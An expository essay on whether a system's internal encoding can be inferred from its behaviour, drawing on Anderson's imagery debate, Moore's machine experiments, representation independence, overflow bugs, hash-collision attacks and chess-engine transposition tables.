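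Nine of the 20 students with the frame found the magic square, while none of those with a single set of cards and no frame did. The frame gave away part of the answer, but not which numbers went where. The students with the frame also improved more than those who had only thought about the game, measured by how many of six games they drew against an unbeatable computer. One student found the magic square but didn't notice that the game was now noughts and crosses.

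### Learning the same game in different forms

Jiajie Zhang, a psychologist at Ohio State University, ran experiments in which he gave students disguised versions of noughts and crosses and recorded what they learned. The students didn't have to invent a representation themselves. In the colour version, each of nine large circles contains two, three or four small coloured circles, and a player wins by taking three large circles that share a colour. There are eight colours, one for each winning line in noughts and crosses.

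| Version | How to win | Centre | Corners | Sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | three circles in a line | middle circle | corner circles | side circles |
| Number | three numbers that add up to 15 | 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 7, 9 |
| Colour | three large circles that share a colour | four small circles | three small circles | two small circles |

*The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes* (Zhang, 1993) also used a version with shapes instead of colours. In the first experiment, 80 students, 20 per version, played against a computer that moved first and never lost. They tried to get ten draws in a row within 50 games. The computer opened in a corner, and a student could draw only by taking the centre, then a side, and then blocking every threat.

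The line version was the easiest, followed by the colour version. The number and shape versions were the hardest, with no clear difference between them. The students' moves may explain these differences. With lines, they strongly favoured the centre. With numbers, they favoured 6 to 9, perhaps because large numbers seem to reach 15 sooner, and chose 5 about as often as they would have by chance. With colours and shapes, they tended to pick the fullest circle available, which led them to take the centre correctly but then to take a corner by mistake.

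In a second experiment with 60 students, the computer opened in the centre, so the students needed two corners to draw. All of them succeeded. The shape version was now about as easy as the line version, because picking the fullest circle led to the right moves. The number version was still the hardest. The groups were small, but the changed order of difficulty supports Waszek's point that a representation's difficulty depends on how it is used.

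Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, studied learning more closely. Ninety students played one of three versions (line, number or colour) until they had ten draws in a row, then did the same with a second version. The computer again opened in the centre. When students were playing their first version, they learned the number version most slowly, and the line version only slightly faster than the colour version.

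Any two corners were enough for a draw, but some students repeated exactly the same moves in all ten games and wrote nothing afterwards to suggest that they knew of alternatives. This fixed strategy was much more common in the number version. The four corners look alike on a grid, but nothing in the rules of number scrabble suggests that 2, 4, 6 and 8 are interchangeable.

Playing one version sometimes affected how students did in the next. Students who had played the number version first needed fewer games to get ten draws in the colour version, but those who had played the colour version first needed more games in the line version. The other four orders had no significant effect.

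Zhang and colleagues think the students carried over a style of play. Students who had learned a fixed sequence looked for another one, which is the quickest way to ten draws. Those who had learned that several moves would work kept varying them, which took longer. If so, the slower students may have understood the game better. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Fixed strategies were more common in the colour version after the number version (60% against 40%) and less common in the line version after the colour version (20% against 40%), but neither difference was statistically significant. There was no sign in the students' early moves that they had carried over the structure of the game itself.

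A player with enough time would not show these differences. Two players can fill the nine cells in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can search them all and choose corresponding moves in every version, provided it settles ties in a corresponding way. The students could consider only a few possibilities and learn from a few games, so the form of the game influenced which strategies they found. Players with such limits can therefore behave differently when given equivalent representations.

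Stockfish's threat inputs are a comparable case in a neural network. They made the engine stronger even though they added no new information about the position. Some of the gain may have come from the extra trained weights that came with the new inputs, rather than from the change in representation.

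## Whether behaviour can reveal the encoding

Changing the representation altered how the students played and how strong Stockfish was, so it might seem possible to infer a system's encoding from its behaviour. Psychologists usually have to try, because they can't read a mind's contents directly. In the 1970s they argued about mental images. One side held that a person who imagines the letter R turning uses something like a picture, with its parts laid out in space. The other held that the person uses propositions, abstract statements such as "stroke 1 meets stroke 2 at a right angle".

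Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data alone could not settle whether people store mental images as pictures or as propositions. He had supported propositions in earlier work, but he thought the arguments on both sides failed. Critics of pictures had pointed out, for instance, that people who forget part of an image tend to lose a meaningful part. Anderson used a chess endgame to sketch a picture theory that could explain this. In his theory, the position is stored as several small overlapping pictures linked to strings of words such as "knight attacks king". Someone who lost one of the pictures would forget a meaningful group of pieces.

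His main point was that a representation by itself yields no predictions. A list of propositions doesn't determine how fast a task is done or what errors occur until someone specifies a process that reads it. Experiments therefore test a representation and its processes together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

Anderson had learned this from an earlier mistake. In 1973 he and Gordon Bower proposed that people remember the ordered list "monkey, tiger, giraffe, cow, donkey" as four facts about neighbours, such as "the monkey is left of the tiger". Comparing the monkey with the donkey should then be slow, because it takes all four facts. Experiments showed the opposite. In *Knowledge Representation in the PUPS Theory*, Anderson and Thompson (1987) recalled being "burned by our representational choice". A rival theory gave each animal a position on a scale (0, 1, 1.5,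 2 and 3) and assumed that people compare distant positions faster.

But the four facts can make the same prediction if a different process uses them. Suppose that remembering the list activates the two outer facts with a strength of 1 and the two inner facts with a strength of 0.5, and that people answer faster when the facts they need have a higher total:

| Comparison | Difference in position | Total activation |
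|---|---|---|
| tiger and giraffe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tiger and cow | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| monkey and cow | 2 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| monkey and donkey | 3 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3 |

The two columns agree for every pair of animals, so response times can't favour either theory.

### A recipe for imitation

In the general argument, Anderson divides a model into three processes. *E* encodes something outside the system as an internal state, *T* turns one internal state into the next, and *D* turns an internal state into a response.

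Now take a second representation, and suppose that a map *f* gives each state of the first a partner in the second. No two states share a partner, and a computable procedure, *f*⁻¹, leads back from each partner to the original. Anderson used *f* to build a second model:

*E*\* = *f* ∘ *E*

*T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹

*D*\* = *D* ∘ *f*⁻¹

The formulas are read from right to left. *T*\* translates a state from the second representation into the first, applies *T*, and translates the result back.

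If the original model is in state *I*, the imitation is in state *f*(*I*). After one step, the imitation's state is

*T*\*(*f*(*I*)) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*I*)))) = *f*(*T*(*I*))

because *f*⁻¹ undoes *f*. That is the partner of the original's new state, so the two models still match, and they go on matching after every further step. When it is time to respond, *D*\*(*f*(*I*)) = *D*(*I*), which is the original's response. The reasoning is the same as in Hoare's condition, except that *f* connects two memories instead of a memory and a task.

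The imitation also takes the same number of steps in the same order. If each step takes as long as the corresponding step in the original, the response times match too.

### The recipe applied to chess

Suppose program A uses a 0x88 board and program B uses a plain row of cells numbered from 0 to 63. For any real square with 0x88 index *s*, the map is

*f*(*s*) = (*s* + (*s* AND 7)) / 2

A's index *s* is 16 × rank + file, and *s* AND 7 keeps its last three bits, which are the file. Adding the file to *s* gives 16 × rank + 2 × file, and half of that is 8 × rank + file, which is B's index. The inverse is *f*⁻¹(*n*) = *n* + (*n* AND 56), because *n* AND 56 keeps the three rank bits, which equal 8 × rank.

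To translate A's whole memory, someone moves the contents of each cell *s* to cell *f*(*s*) and converts any square numbers stored elsewhere, such as the king's square. The side to move and the castling rights stay as they are. Here is how B moves a rook one square north from d5 if it follows Anderson's recipe to the letter:

```
d5 in program B                          35
back to 0x88:   35 + (35 AND 56)         35 + 32 = 67
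add 16                                   83
edge test:      83 AND 0x88              zero: on the board
forward again:  (83 + (83 AND 7)) / 2    (83 + 3) / 2 = 43
```

Cell 43 is d6 in B's numbering. B could have reached it directly by adding 8 to 35. The same shortcut works from every square, since moving up one rank adds 16 to A's index and 8 to B's. The knight's offsets convert in the same way. For example, +33 in A becomes +17 in B.

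The edge test doesn't translate so neatly. A step east from h1 takes A from cell 7 to cell 8, which is off the board. But *f*(8) = (8 + 0) / 2 = 4, and 4 is B's index for e1. Cells 4 and 8 share a partner, so *f* is one-to-one only on the 64 real squares. B therefore has to make the test before it translates the result forward, as in the calculation above. If B stays in its own numbering throughout, it has no spare bits to test and needs a separate rule for each direction:

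| Step | A adds | B adds | The piece has left B's board if |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 16 | 8 | the result is above 63 |
| south | −16 | −8 | the result is below 0 |
| east | 1 | 1 | the last three bits of the result are 000 |
| west | −1 | −1 | the last three bits of the result are 111 |

Program A needs only its one test for all four.

Differences between squares are ambiguous in B's numbering, so B also can't use the difference alone to look up whether a queen could attack along a line. It can convert both squares to 0x88 before subtracting, or use the larger table indexed by both squares. Either way, it gets the same answer as A.

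The programs can also settle ties the same way. If A examines squares in numerical order and keeps the first of several equally good moves, B can do so too, because *f* keeps the squares in the same order. An opponent who sees only the moves has no evidence about which program is playing.

### Turning a letter

Anderson's worked example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard. They showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of 1s and 0s. The model turns the grid a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid.

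Anderson's propositional model describes an R as five straight strokes and a half-circle, with their lengths, the angles between them and the directions of five points from a sixth. Turning the letter changes only the five directions, so the model can add the same small angle to each. Following the recipe literally, it would instead draw a grid from the description, turn the grid slightly and convert it back into a description. A greater tilt takes more steps, as in the picture model. Anderson thought the propositional model was the more plausible of the two.

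Anderson argued that changing a direction stored as a number a little at a time is no more arbitrary than turning a picture slowly. A system that stores directions as numbers could correct the whole tilt at once, but a computer can also give a grid a quarter turn in one pass, without going through the angles between. In both models, the small steps come from the process that changes the encoding.

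### What the proof assumes

The proof doesn't apply if the second representation loses a distinction that affects behaviour. A chess program that doesn't record castling rights can't imitate one that does, because it will eventually castle illegally or miss a legal chance to castle. Anderson and Thompson give the example of a memory that stores a list and its mirror image in the same way, and so would confuse left and right.

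Behaviour can therefore show that a system keeps certain information, but not that it keeps nothing more. A program that stores full positions can compute their hash keys and confuse all the same positions as a program that stores only the keys, but the second program can't imitate the first. Similarly, a solver for Amarel's river puzzle might store all the missionaries' names without the names ever affecting a crossing.

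The map also needs a computable inverse, or nobody could carry out the imitation. Anderson thought this a weak requirement. To find the partner of a state, one can look for an outside stimulus that would produce the state and then encode that stimulus in the other representation. For the two chess programs, this means printing A's position and typing it into B. In general, though, a computable procedure can still take too long to be practical.

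This way of constructing the map also misses some internal states. Halfway through a search, a chess program's memory contains the moves it has tried and their scores, and no position typed in from outside would immediately put the program in that state. Programmers can translate these extra contents because they know what each memory cell means. For a mind, we would have to make the further assumption that a suitable map exists.

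Anderson also let the imitation use any computable process. B can easily carry out its translated steps because its processor can add, shift and AND. A machine such as Belle, whose signals travel along fixed wires, might be unable to perform them.

Anderson's last assumption was that the imitation could run its steps fast enough to make up for any extra ones. If B follows the literal recipe, it uses seven instructions for one rook step: two to translate the square back, one to add 16, one for the edge test and three to translate forward. A uses two, so B would take longer if both ran instructions at the same speed. But an observer who sees only the outside of a sealed box can't rule out a faster processor.

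But a faster processor speeds up every operation, including those that already took the two programs equally long. B would have to pause during those to avoid finishing too soon. Any program can pause, so the imitation remains possible, but it would be odd for an engineer to build it or for a brain to work that way. B can also avoid the problem by using the direct steps in the table, which shows that an imitation can require far less than the literal recipe does. Anderson's proof establishes that at least one imitation exists, but not how simple the simplest one is.

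### Critics and strong equivalence

Frederick Hayes-Roth of the RAND Corporation thought the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions. His *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978) listed five fallacies. One was to assume that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Another was to think that a propositional model deserves equal credit once it can account for the data behind an image model. He argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that the differences between picture-like models and their rivals appear to do so.

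The last claim is compatible with Anderson's. A different representation usually changes performance if the processes stay fixed, as it did for the students who played number scrabble, but changing the processes as well can cancel the difference. The disagreement is about how much freedom a theorist should have to change the processes along with the representation.

The point about credit is harder to dismiss, because most scientists would give more credit to a theory that predicts a result than to a rival that has to be adjusted afterwards. Anderson had accepted in his original paper that a successful prediction supports the combination of representation and process that produced it. He did not think it supports the representation alone, since other processes paired with the same representation would have led to other predictions. He added that researchers often feel that a representation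 implies a result when nobody has derived it.

Zenon Pylyshyn, who also favoured propositions, published a critique in 1979. A model that only produces the right outputs has weak, or behavioural, equivalence to the mind. Pylyshyn demanded strong equivalence, in which the model also goes through the same process. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller explains that this means each intermediate state of one procedure corresponds to exactly one in the other, and whenever the first procedure goes from one state to another, the second goes between the corresponding states.

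David Buller, a philosopher, takes an example from Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be computing

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*

or it might add 2*n* − *n* at the end instead of *n*. No input could separate these by its output. For the input 6, both programs compute the product 120, but the first then adds 6, while the second works out 12 − 6 before it adds anything. Flanagan was willing to accept both formulas as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about what happens inside it, so at most one can be true.

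By Buller's definition, though, Anderson's imitation is strongly equivalent to the original, because the map *f* pairs the states and *T*\* was built to pair the steps. Anderson welcomed the feeling that the distinction between two such models is "almost meaningless". Whether the chess programs match depends on what counts as a step. They match exactly if moving a rook by one square is a step, but not if each processor instruction is a step, because two instructions in A correspond to seven in the literal version of B.

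Pylyshyn therefore needed a principled way to decide what the basic steps are. In *Computation and cognition* (Pylyshyn, 1980), he used the term "functional architecture" for the mind's fixed capacities, which are roughly like a processor's built-in instructions. A theorist who may adjust these capacities after every experiment can fit almost any result, so Pylyshyn required independent evidence for them. His test was whether a capacity is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that a person's goals, beliefs and knowledge can't influence it. For example, if people could turn a mental image faster because they believed the object was light, a theorist couldn't treat the speed of turning as a fixed property of the architecture. Pylyshyn argued that many models of the time failed this test.

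His proposal challenges the premises about processes and speed, not the algebra. If a system has a known set of operations, each taking a known time, most imitations will be impossible or take the wrong time. An engineer can look up a processor's instructions in a manual, but a psychologist has to infer the mind's architecture, largely from behaviour, so the constraint is only as strong as that inference. There is also more than one way to divide a cognitive architecture into levels. As Varma (2014) points out in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, Pylyshyn, Anderson and Allen Newell each had a scheme for doing so.

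Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979) without giving up the central idea. Eight years later, Anderson and Thompson still held that two representations are "notational variants" if they preserve the same distinctions and have matching processes. But they thought the choice of notation mattered, because a good one makes a theory's predictions easier to derive and explain.

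### Evidence besides behaviour

Anderson accepted that evidence could bear on the choice, and he thought direct observation of the brain would be the best guide. If someone found a grid of data on the brain's surface that matched the object a person was imagining, he thought it would be unreasonable to go on doubting the picture theory. Nobody had such evidence in 1978. Studies had linked the right half of the brain to spatial tasks and the left to verbal ones, but Anderson noted that both halves might use propositions and differ in their processes. Being able to look inside a system doesn't always solve the problem, as later work on neural networks showed.

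He also considered parsimony, the preference for theories with fewer assumptions. A theory with a single abstract code for words and pictures needs only one set of laws, so the propositional theory starts with an advantage. It would lose that advantage if experiments kept finding different laws for the two kinds of material, because each difference would require a new exception.

Anderson found an argument from efficiency "quite compelling", although it contradicted the one from parsimony. The programming language LISP originally stored everything as lists. Its later version INTERLISP added arrays and strings because some tasks were too slow with lists alone. A brain that handles spatial, verbal and abstract information might benefit from three codes for the same reason. Anderson concluded that criteria like parsimony and efficiency might reveal how many codes there are, but not what kind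 they are.

Buller distrusts simplicity as a guide, because the brain doesn't always use the most efficient procedure. In a 1966 study by Saul Sternberg, people seemed to search a whole memorised list even after finding the target digit. Buller is also cautious about Pylyshyn's main kind of evidence, which compares how difficult different inputs are for a system. He argues that it can favour one program over another only if each kind of computational state corresponds to a kind of brain state. If the same step could be a different physical process each time, there would be no reason to expect it to take the same time. He therefore wants psychologists to study programs and brains together.

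Anderson concluded that psychologists could build a model that accounts for the data and stop trying to prove that it is the only one. Such a model is still testable, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes every model that makes the same predictions. He thought no theory of imagery came close to explaining the existing results, so psychologists had plenty to do without settling whether the mind contains pictures.

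### Experiments on a sealed machine

Anderson's imitation never behaves differently from the original, however long the experiment lasts. Machines whose behaviour does eventually differ can also be hard to tell apart. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved the basic results in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states. An experimenter gives a machine an input and sees an output that depends on its current state. The input and current state together determine the next state.

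Imagine a box with a button that switches a lamp on or off at each press. The box needs only two states, "on" and "off", to behave this way. But it might instead count presses in a cycle of four and light the lamp on the first and third. No amount of pressing the button could distinguish these two machines. A third machine might count its first 1,000 presses and then stop responding, but nobody could discover this difference before press 1,001.

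Moore proved that for every machine and every finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a longer experiment. For example, a chess program could play exactly like Stockfish for 10,000 games and then resign on the first move of the next. No experiment can therefore identify a completely unknown machine from among all possible ones.

An experiment can also destroy the evidence it was meant to collect. Suppose a box has a red button, a green button and a lamp that is off, and that it starts in one of three states:

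- In the first state, the red button lights the lamp for good.
- In the second, the green button does.
- In the third, neither button ever has any effect.

The wrong button moves the box from the first or second state into the third. Someone who presses red and sees no light knows that the box began in the second or third state, but it is now in the third either way, so no further press can show where it started. Moore's paper contains a machine like this, in which some experiment can distinguish any given pair of states but no single experiment can always determine the starting state. With a second copy in the same starting state, the experimenter could have tried both buttons. Software testers can usually restart or copy a program, but a psychologist can't return a person to an earlier state of mind.

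More encouragingly, Moore also showed that a long enough experiment can identify a machine, apart from differences that never affect its output, if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and the machine can get from any state to any other. The result is a table listing each state's output and the next state for each input. The experimenter has to invent the names of the states. Since Anderson's map only pairs each state with a partner, programs A and B yield the same table. The experimenter could use it to predict every move the programs could make, but not to tell whether the memory had 64 cells or 128.

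### Data types with no way in

Behaviour can hide an encoding. This is a problem for psychologists, but programmers often want it, as Parnas did when he proposed information hiding. John Reynolds and John Mitchell turned part of that design principle into theorems about programming languages, under the name representation independence. According to *Representation Independence and Data Abstraction* (1986), programs that use a stack should depend on how it behaves when they add and remove items, not on how it is stored. The same should hold for data types that programmers define themselves.

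Reynolds introduced the idea in 1983 with a story about complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane. Professor Descartes tells his students that a complex number is a pair of coordinates, while Professor Bessel tells his that it is a distance from the origin and an angle. Each then explains how to add and multiply them. After the first lecture, the registrar swaps the two classes by mistake. Neither professor ever tells the new students anything false, because from then on both use only the operations and never mention what a complex number is made of.

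Take the number *i*, which is one unit above the origin, and multiply it by itself:

```
Descartes   (0, 1) × (0, 1)        =  (0×0 − 1×1, 0×1 + 1×0)  =  (−1, 0)
Bessel      (1, 90°) × (1, 90°)    =  (1×1, 90° + 90°)        =  (1, 180°)
```

Both results stand for the same point, one unit left of the origin, and both professors would give its horizontal coordinate as −1.

The proof links each of Descartes's pairs to every pair of Bessel's that stands for the same point. If the inputs to an operation are linked, so are the results, and whenever an operation returns an ordinary number, it returns the same one in both versions. A program that starts with linked values and uses only these operations therefore produces the same output in both versions. The argument is similar to Anderson's but doesn't need a one-to-one map. Descartes's pair for the origin, (0, 0), is linked to every pair of Bessel's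 with a distance of 0, whatever the angle.

The theorem also sets a definite rule about access, whereas Anderson was free to choose the processes. A programming language can enforce the rule by checking types, the kinds of value each operation accepts and returns. Mitchell and Plotkin (1988) describe an operation that returns the first coordinate of a complex number. The operation's input is a pair of real numbers inside the type's declaration, but outside it the input is only "complex", and the language rejects any attempt to take it apart.

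The guarantee fails if the program can access the stored data in some other way. Suppose a chess module answers questions about the position but also lets its users read its array. At the start of a game, a user can tell a 0x88 board from a 64-cell board by reading cell 16, which is a2 and contains a white pawn on the 0x88 board but is a3 and empty on the 64-cell board.

Real programs can reveal their encoding in less obvious ways. Many languages let two parts of a program hold references to the same data, so each can see the other's changes. Banerjee and Naumann (2005), in *Ownership Confinement Ensures Representation Independence for Object-Oriented Programs*, noted that earlier proofs of representation independence covered many languages but not shared references to data that can change. As the title indicates, their remedy is to confine such references so that outside code can't access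 the representation.

Even a perfect seal of this kind only keeps the results of operations from revealing the encoding. Reynolds's professors calculate with exact numbers, but a computer rounds them, so the two formulas for multiplication can give results that differ in the last digit. The two versions may also take different amounts of time, which a user can measure.

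## Traces that an encoding leaves in behaviour

A program's behaviour sometimes reveals how it stores its data, though rarely when the program is working well. The clearest cases occur when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, or when someone supplies input that the encoding handles badly.

### Numbers that run out of bits

In the 1980 arcade game *Pac-Man*, the player clears a maze of dots to reach the next level. A row of fruit at the bottom of the screen shows one piece for each level so far, up to seven. At level 256, the right half of the screen fills with a jumble of letters, symbols and coloured blocks.

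The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Pac-Man (Arcade)* traces this to the code that works out how many fruits to draw, and credits the analysis to Don Hodges. That code uses a single byte for the level number, and a byte has no room for 256:

```
255              1111 1111
add 1          1 0000 0000
the byte keeps   0000 0000    0
```

Pac-Man's fruit-drawing routine draws a fruit, subtracts 1 from the number left to draw, and stops if the result is 0. If it starts from 6, it draws six fruits. If it starts from 0, the first subtraction wraps round to 255, so it draws 256 times, as Perfect Pac-Man (2021) describes. It soon runs out of real fruit and draws whatever bytes come next in memory.

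A player who had never seen the code could infer that the game reduces the level number to eight bits somewhere. But a game with a two-byte counter that passed only the lower byte to the fruit routine would look the same at level 256. The two versions might differ at level 257, where the one-byte counter would have started over, but nobody can get there by ordinary play. Finishing a level requires eating 244 dots, and Set Side B's *Wherefore Pac-Man's Split Screen?* explains that the damaged maze doesn't contain that many.

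The shape of the damage is also evidence of how the screen is laid out in memory. The fruits fill the intended row, then the row below it, and then the maze, starting in the upper right corner and covering just over half of it. If consecutive memory cells ran across the maze from the top, the damage would cover the top half. Since it covers the right half, the cells presumably run down the screen in columns. Or the machine could store the picture in rows and show it on a monitor turned on its side, as many arcade cabinets did.

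In June 2017 people with older iPhones and iPads found that they could no longer play live games on Chess.com. The site numbers its games, and the numbers had passed 2,147,483,647, which is 2^31 − 1. A signed 32-bit number uses its highest bit to mark negative values, so this is the largest it can hold:

```
2,147,483,647    0111 1111 1111 1111 1111 1111 1111 1111
add 1            1000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000
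```

Read as a signed number, the second row is −2,147,483,648. Quartz's *A popular chess app inadvertently broke the mathematical limits* reports that the app crashed when someone opened a game numbered above 2,147,483,647.

Chess.com said that 32-bit devices couldn't handle such numbers. The Loop's *32-bit iOS devices locked out of chess.com* (2017) instead attributed the fault to the variable that held the game number. This is more accurate, because a 32-bit processor can work with larger numbers by using two 32-bit words for each. It is also consistent with the company's expectation that it could fix the problem within 48 hours without anyone replacing their iPad. According to Inverse, Chess.com's staff had trouble reproducing the fault because most of their devices were 64-bit. The app probably used an integer type whose size depends on the device.

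The point at which the Chess.com app failed is good evidence that it handled game numbers as signed 32-bit integers, since unsigned ones would have lasted until 4,294,967,295. It doesn't show which part of the app did this. A 64-bit variable would have failed at the same point if another part of the app had converted its value to a signed 32-bit integer. The failure also doesn't show how the app stored the board. YouTube's view counter approached the signed 32-bit limit in 2014 because of the song "Gangnam Style".

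### Slow in one direction

A program can also give the right answer but take longer than it would with another encoding. Large matrices are a common example. A processor fetches memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, and keeps recently used blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. A 64-byte block holds eight numbers of eight bytes each.

Suppose a program stores a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns one row after another. If it adds up the numbers along the rows, it uses all eight numbers in each block before moving on, so it fetches 12.5 million blocks. If it goes down the columns, consecutive numbers are 80,000 bytes apart, so each is in a different block. By the time it starts the second column, it has fetched 10,000 blocks, and the cache may have discarded the first ones. In the worst case, it fetches a block for every number, 100 million in all.

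Someone who times both jobs can therefore make a reasonable guess at the storage order. If columns take much longer, the matrix is probably stored by rows. If the times are equal, the program may keep one copy in each order or store the matrix as small square tiles, or the whole matrix may fit in the cache.

A chessboard stored as one byte per square fills exactly one 64-byte block if the array starts at a block boundary. The program can then go along the ranks or up the files without fetching another block, so this test cannot show how it numbers the squares.

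### Inputs chosen to collide

A hash table is fast only if its keys are well spread out across its slots. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes an attack on a common design in which each slot holds a list of all the keys that belong there. To add a key, the program first compares it with the keys already in that list to check for duplicates. If all the keys belong in the same slot, the second key takes one comparison, the third takes two, and *n* keys take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total, which is about four billion for 90,000 keys.

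Crosby and Wallach tested two versions of the programming language Perl, 5.6.1 and 5.8.0, which used different hash functions. Both functions read a string one character at a time and update a 32-bit number as they go. This allowed a shortcut:

1. Start the number at 0 and search for eight-letter strings that bring it back to 0. For Perl 5.6.1, Crosby and Wallach found 46.
2. Join any three of these strings together. The number returns to 0 after each part, so the joined string also gives 0.
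3. Use every combination. There are 46^3 = 97,336 of them, and they all belong in the same slot.

They made a file of about 90,000 colliding strings for each version, and loaded both files into both versions:

| Strings designed for | Time in Perl 5.6.1 | Time in Perl 5.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1 | 6,506 seconds | under 2 seconds |
| Perl 5.8.0 | under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |

Anyone with these two files and a clock could tell which version was inside a sealed box, unless the box held an imitation with deliberate pauses, which Anderson's argument allows.

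The test can only partly identify an encoding. Crosby and Wallach had to know the hash functions before they could design the strings, so the timings confirmed a guess about the encoding and would have been hard to interpret without one. They also expected the attack to work at least as well on tables that put a colliding key in another free slot. A slow result therefore shows that the keys collide, but not how the table stores them when they do.

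Their other main target was Bro, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. To detect someone trying one port after another on a machine, Bro kept a hash table of source addresses and ports, and hashed each pair by XORing the two. Flipping a bit in the address and the matching bit in the port leaves the XOR unchanged. The registers in Deep Blue's chips confused pairs of knights for the same reason. Bro took 0.86 minutes to process about 64,000 random packets and 44.5 minutes to process the same number of packets whose hashes collided. When the colliding packets arrived over a network at only 16 kilobits per second, Bro fell behind and missed up to 71% of the traffic.

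In other programs the effect was much smaller. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes to load 143,000 colliding addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones. An outsider might attribute that difference to a busy network. Dan Bernstein's DNS cache, which stores the addresses of websites, stops searching a list after 100 entries and treats the item as missing. This limits the delay but leaves a different trace, because the cache then has to request information it has already stored.

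Crosby and Wallach recommended choosing the hash function at random each time a program starts, from a family in which any two keys are unlikely to collide. An attacker who doesn't know the choice can't prepare the strings. The protection slows hashing somewhat. On short inputs from a large block of memory, their fastest function of this kind processed 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for plain XOR. Holmes (2019) recounts in *Efficiently Generating Python Hash Collisions* that programmers were slow to take the advice, and that Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde demonstrated the same attack on web servers in 2011.

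### A position without its history

A chess engine's hash table stores the results of earlier analysis. Programmers call it a transposition table, because a transposition is a different order of moves that leads to the same position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, lists what an entry typically contains: a key to identify the position, how many moves ahead the engine searched, the resulting score, whether that score is exact or only a limit, and the best move.

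Two positions with the same pieces on the same squares can need different scores. *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022) gives castling and Go's rules against repeating an earlier board as examples. Zobrist keys, which programs use to look up stored scores, usually cover castling rights but not the earlier positions that matter for repetition. A program can therefore reuse a score that is wrong for the current game. Researchers call this the graph-history interaction problem.

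Here is how it can mislead a chess engine. Suppose it is White's turn in position P, and the only way to win is a move that leads to position X. The engine reaches P along two different lines:

```
first line     X → A → B → P → X again
second line            C → P → X
```

Many engines score a position as a draw as soon as it repeats within a line, without waiting for the third appearance. In the first line, X has already occurred, so the engine scores P as a draw and stores that result under P's key. In the second line, X is new and White is winning. But P has the same key in both lines, so the engine reuses the draw score and may steer away from a won game. If it had examined the second line first, it could have headed for a supposed win that the opponent could turn into a draw.

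An observer could look for this by having the engine evaluate P after it has analysed the first line, and again after restarting it with an empty table. If the score changes, the engine is reusing results that don't apply. It may still keep a complete list of earlier positions for claiming draws and leave the list out only when it computes the key. The score could also change after a restart if the engine had been using results stored for an unrelated position.

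Putting the whole history into the key would prevent the error, but then the same position reached by two routes would have two keys, and the engine would lose most of the table's benefit. Engine programmers generally accept the risk. According to *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025), they also tend not to specify what a stored score means. The entry records whether the score is exact, but not which tree of possible moves it is exact for, so in Hoare's terms the table has no stated abstraction function.

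### Collisions on purpose

Chess programmers have long worried about collisions, in which unrelated positions share a key. In *The Effect of Hash Signature Collisions in a Chess Program* (2005), Robert Hyatt and Anthony Cozzie tested how much harm collisions do by deliberately making their engines confuse positions.

Their first idea was to compare fewer bits of each key. Hyatt explained in the TalkChess thread *Comparing results* that this produced too few errors, because the other bits of the key had usually led the program to the right entry. They then forced errors at a fixed rate. For one error in 1,000 lookups, the program made 999 normal lookups, then went to a wrong entry on the next and accepted whatever was there, so the false scores were real scores that belonged to other positions.

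Hyatt ran the test on his program Crafty, and Cozzie got similar results with his own program, Zappa. Hyatt recalled in *hash collisions* (2020) that one error per million positions caused no problems and one per 10,000 had very little effect. In an earlier thread, *TT Key Collisions, Workarounds?*, he wrote that even one in 1,000 made no big difference. A reader of that thread thought the paper showed the program choosing a different move half the time. Harm Geert Muller replied that a change of that size probably came from switching the use of stored scores on and off, not from collisions.

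Ed Schröder later tested how often hash collisions changed the moves chosen by his engine ProDeo. His post *Measuring Hash Collisions (once again)* (2020) compares 48-bit and 56-bit keys in games at four search depths. At the three lower depths, collisions changed none of 5,088 moves. At the greatest depth, the shorter key had 368 collisions and the longer one had 13. Collisions changed one of the 1,527 moves at that depth, from one queen move to another.

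Most errors disappear because of how an engine chooses moves. Suppose White has three moves, worth 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 pawns, so the position is worth 0.5. If a collision changes the 0.2 to −4, White still has the move worth 0.5. If it changes the 0.2 to +7, the position seems to be worth 7. But Black had a choice one move earlier, and if another move would have limited White to 0.6, Black now appears to prefer that one, which shrinks the error from almost seven pawns to a tenth of a pawn. *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs*, a web page, says that such errors are usually "minimaxed away" like this within a few levels of the search.

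Stockfish relies on this tolerance. At the time of Schröder's test, it stored only 16 bits of each key and checked three entries per lookup. If the table is full, a lookup that should find nothing finds a false match about once in 21,845 times (2^16 / 3). An engine that made a million such lookups a second would accept about 46 false matches a second. Muller estimated that the shorter keys leave room for nearly twice as many entries, which gains about 8 Elo points. The collisions seem to lose fewer points than that. Opponents would notice only that the engine was very strong, as they did when Stockfish 18 had impossible features in its network's total.

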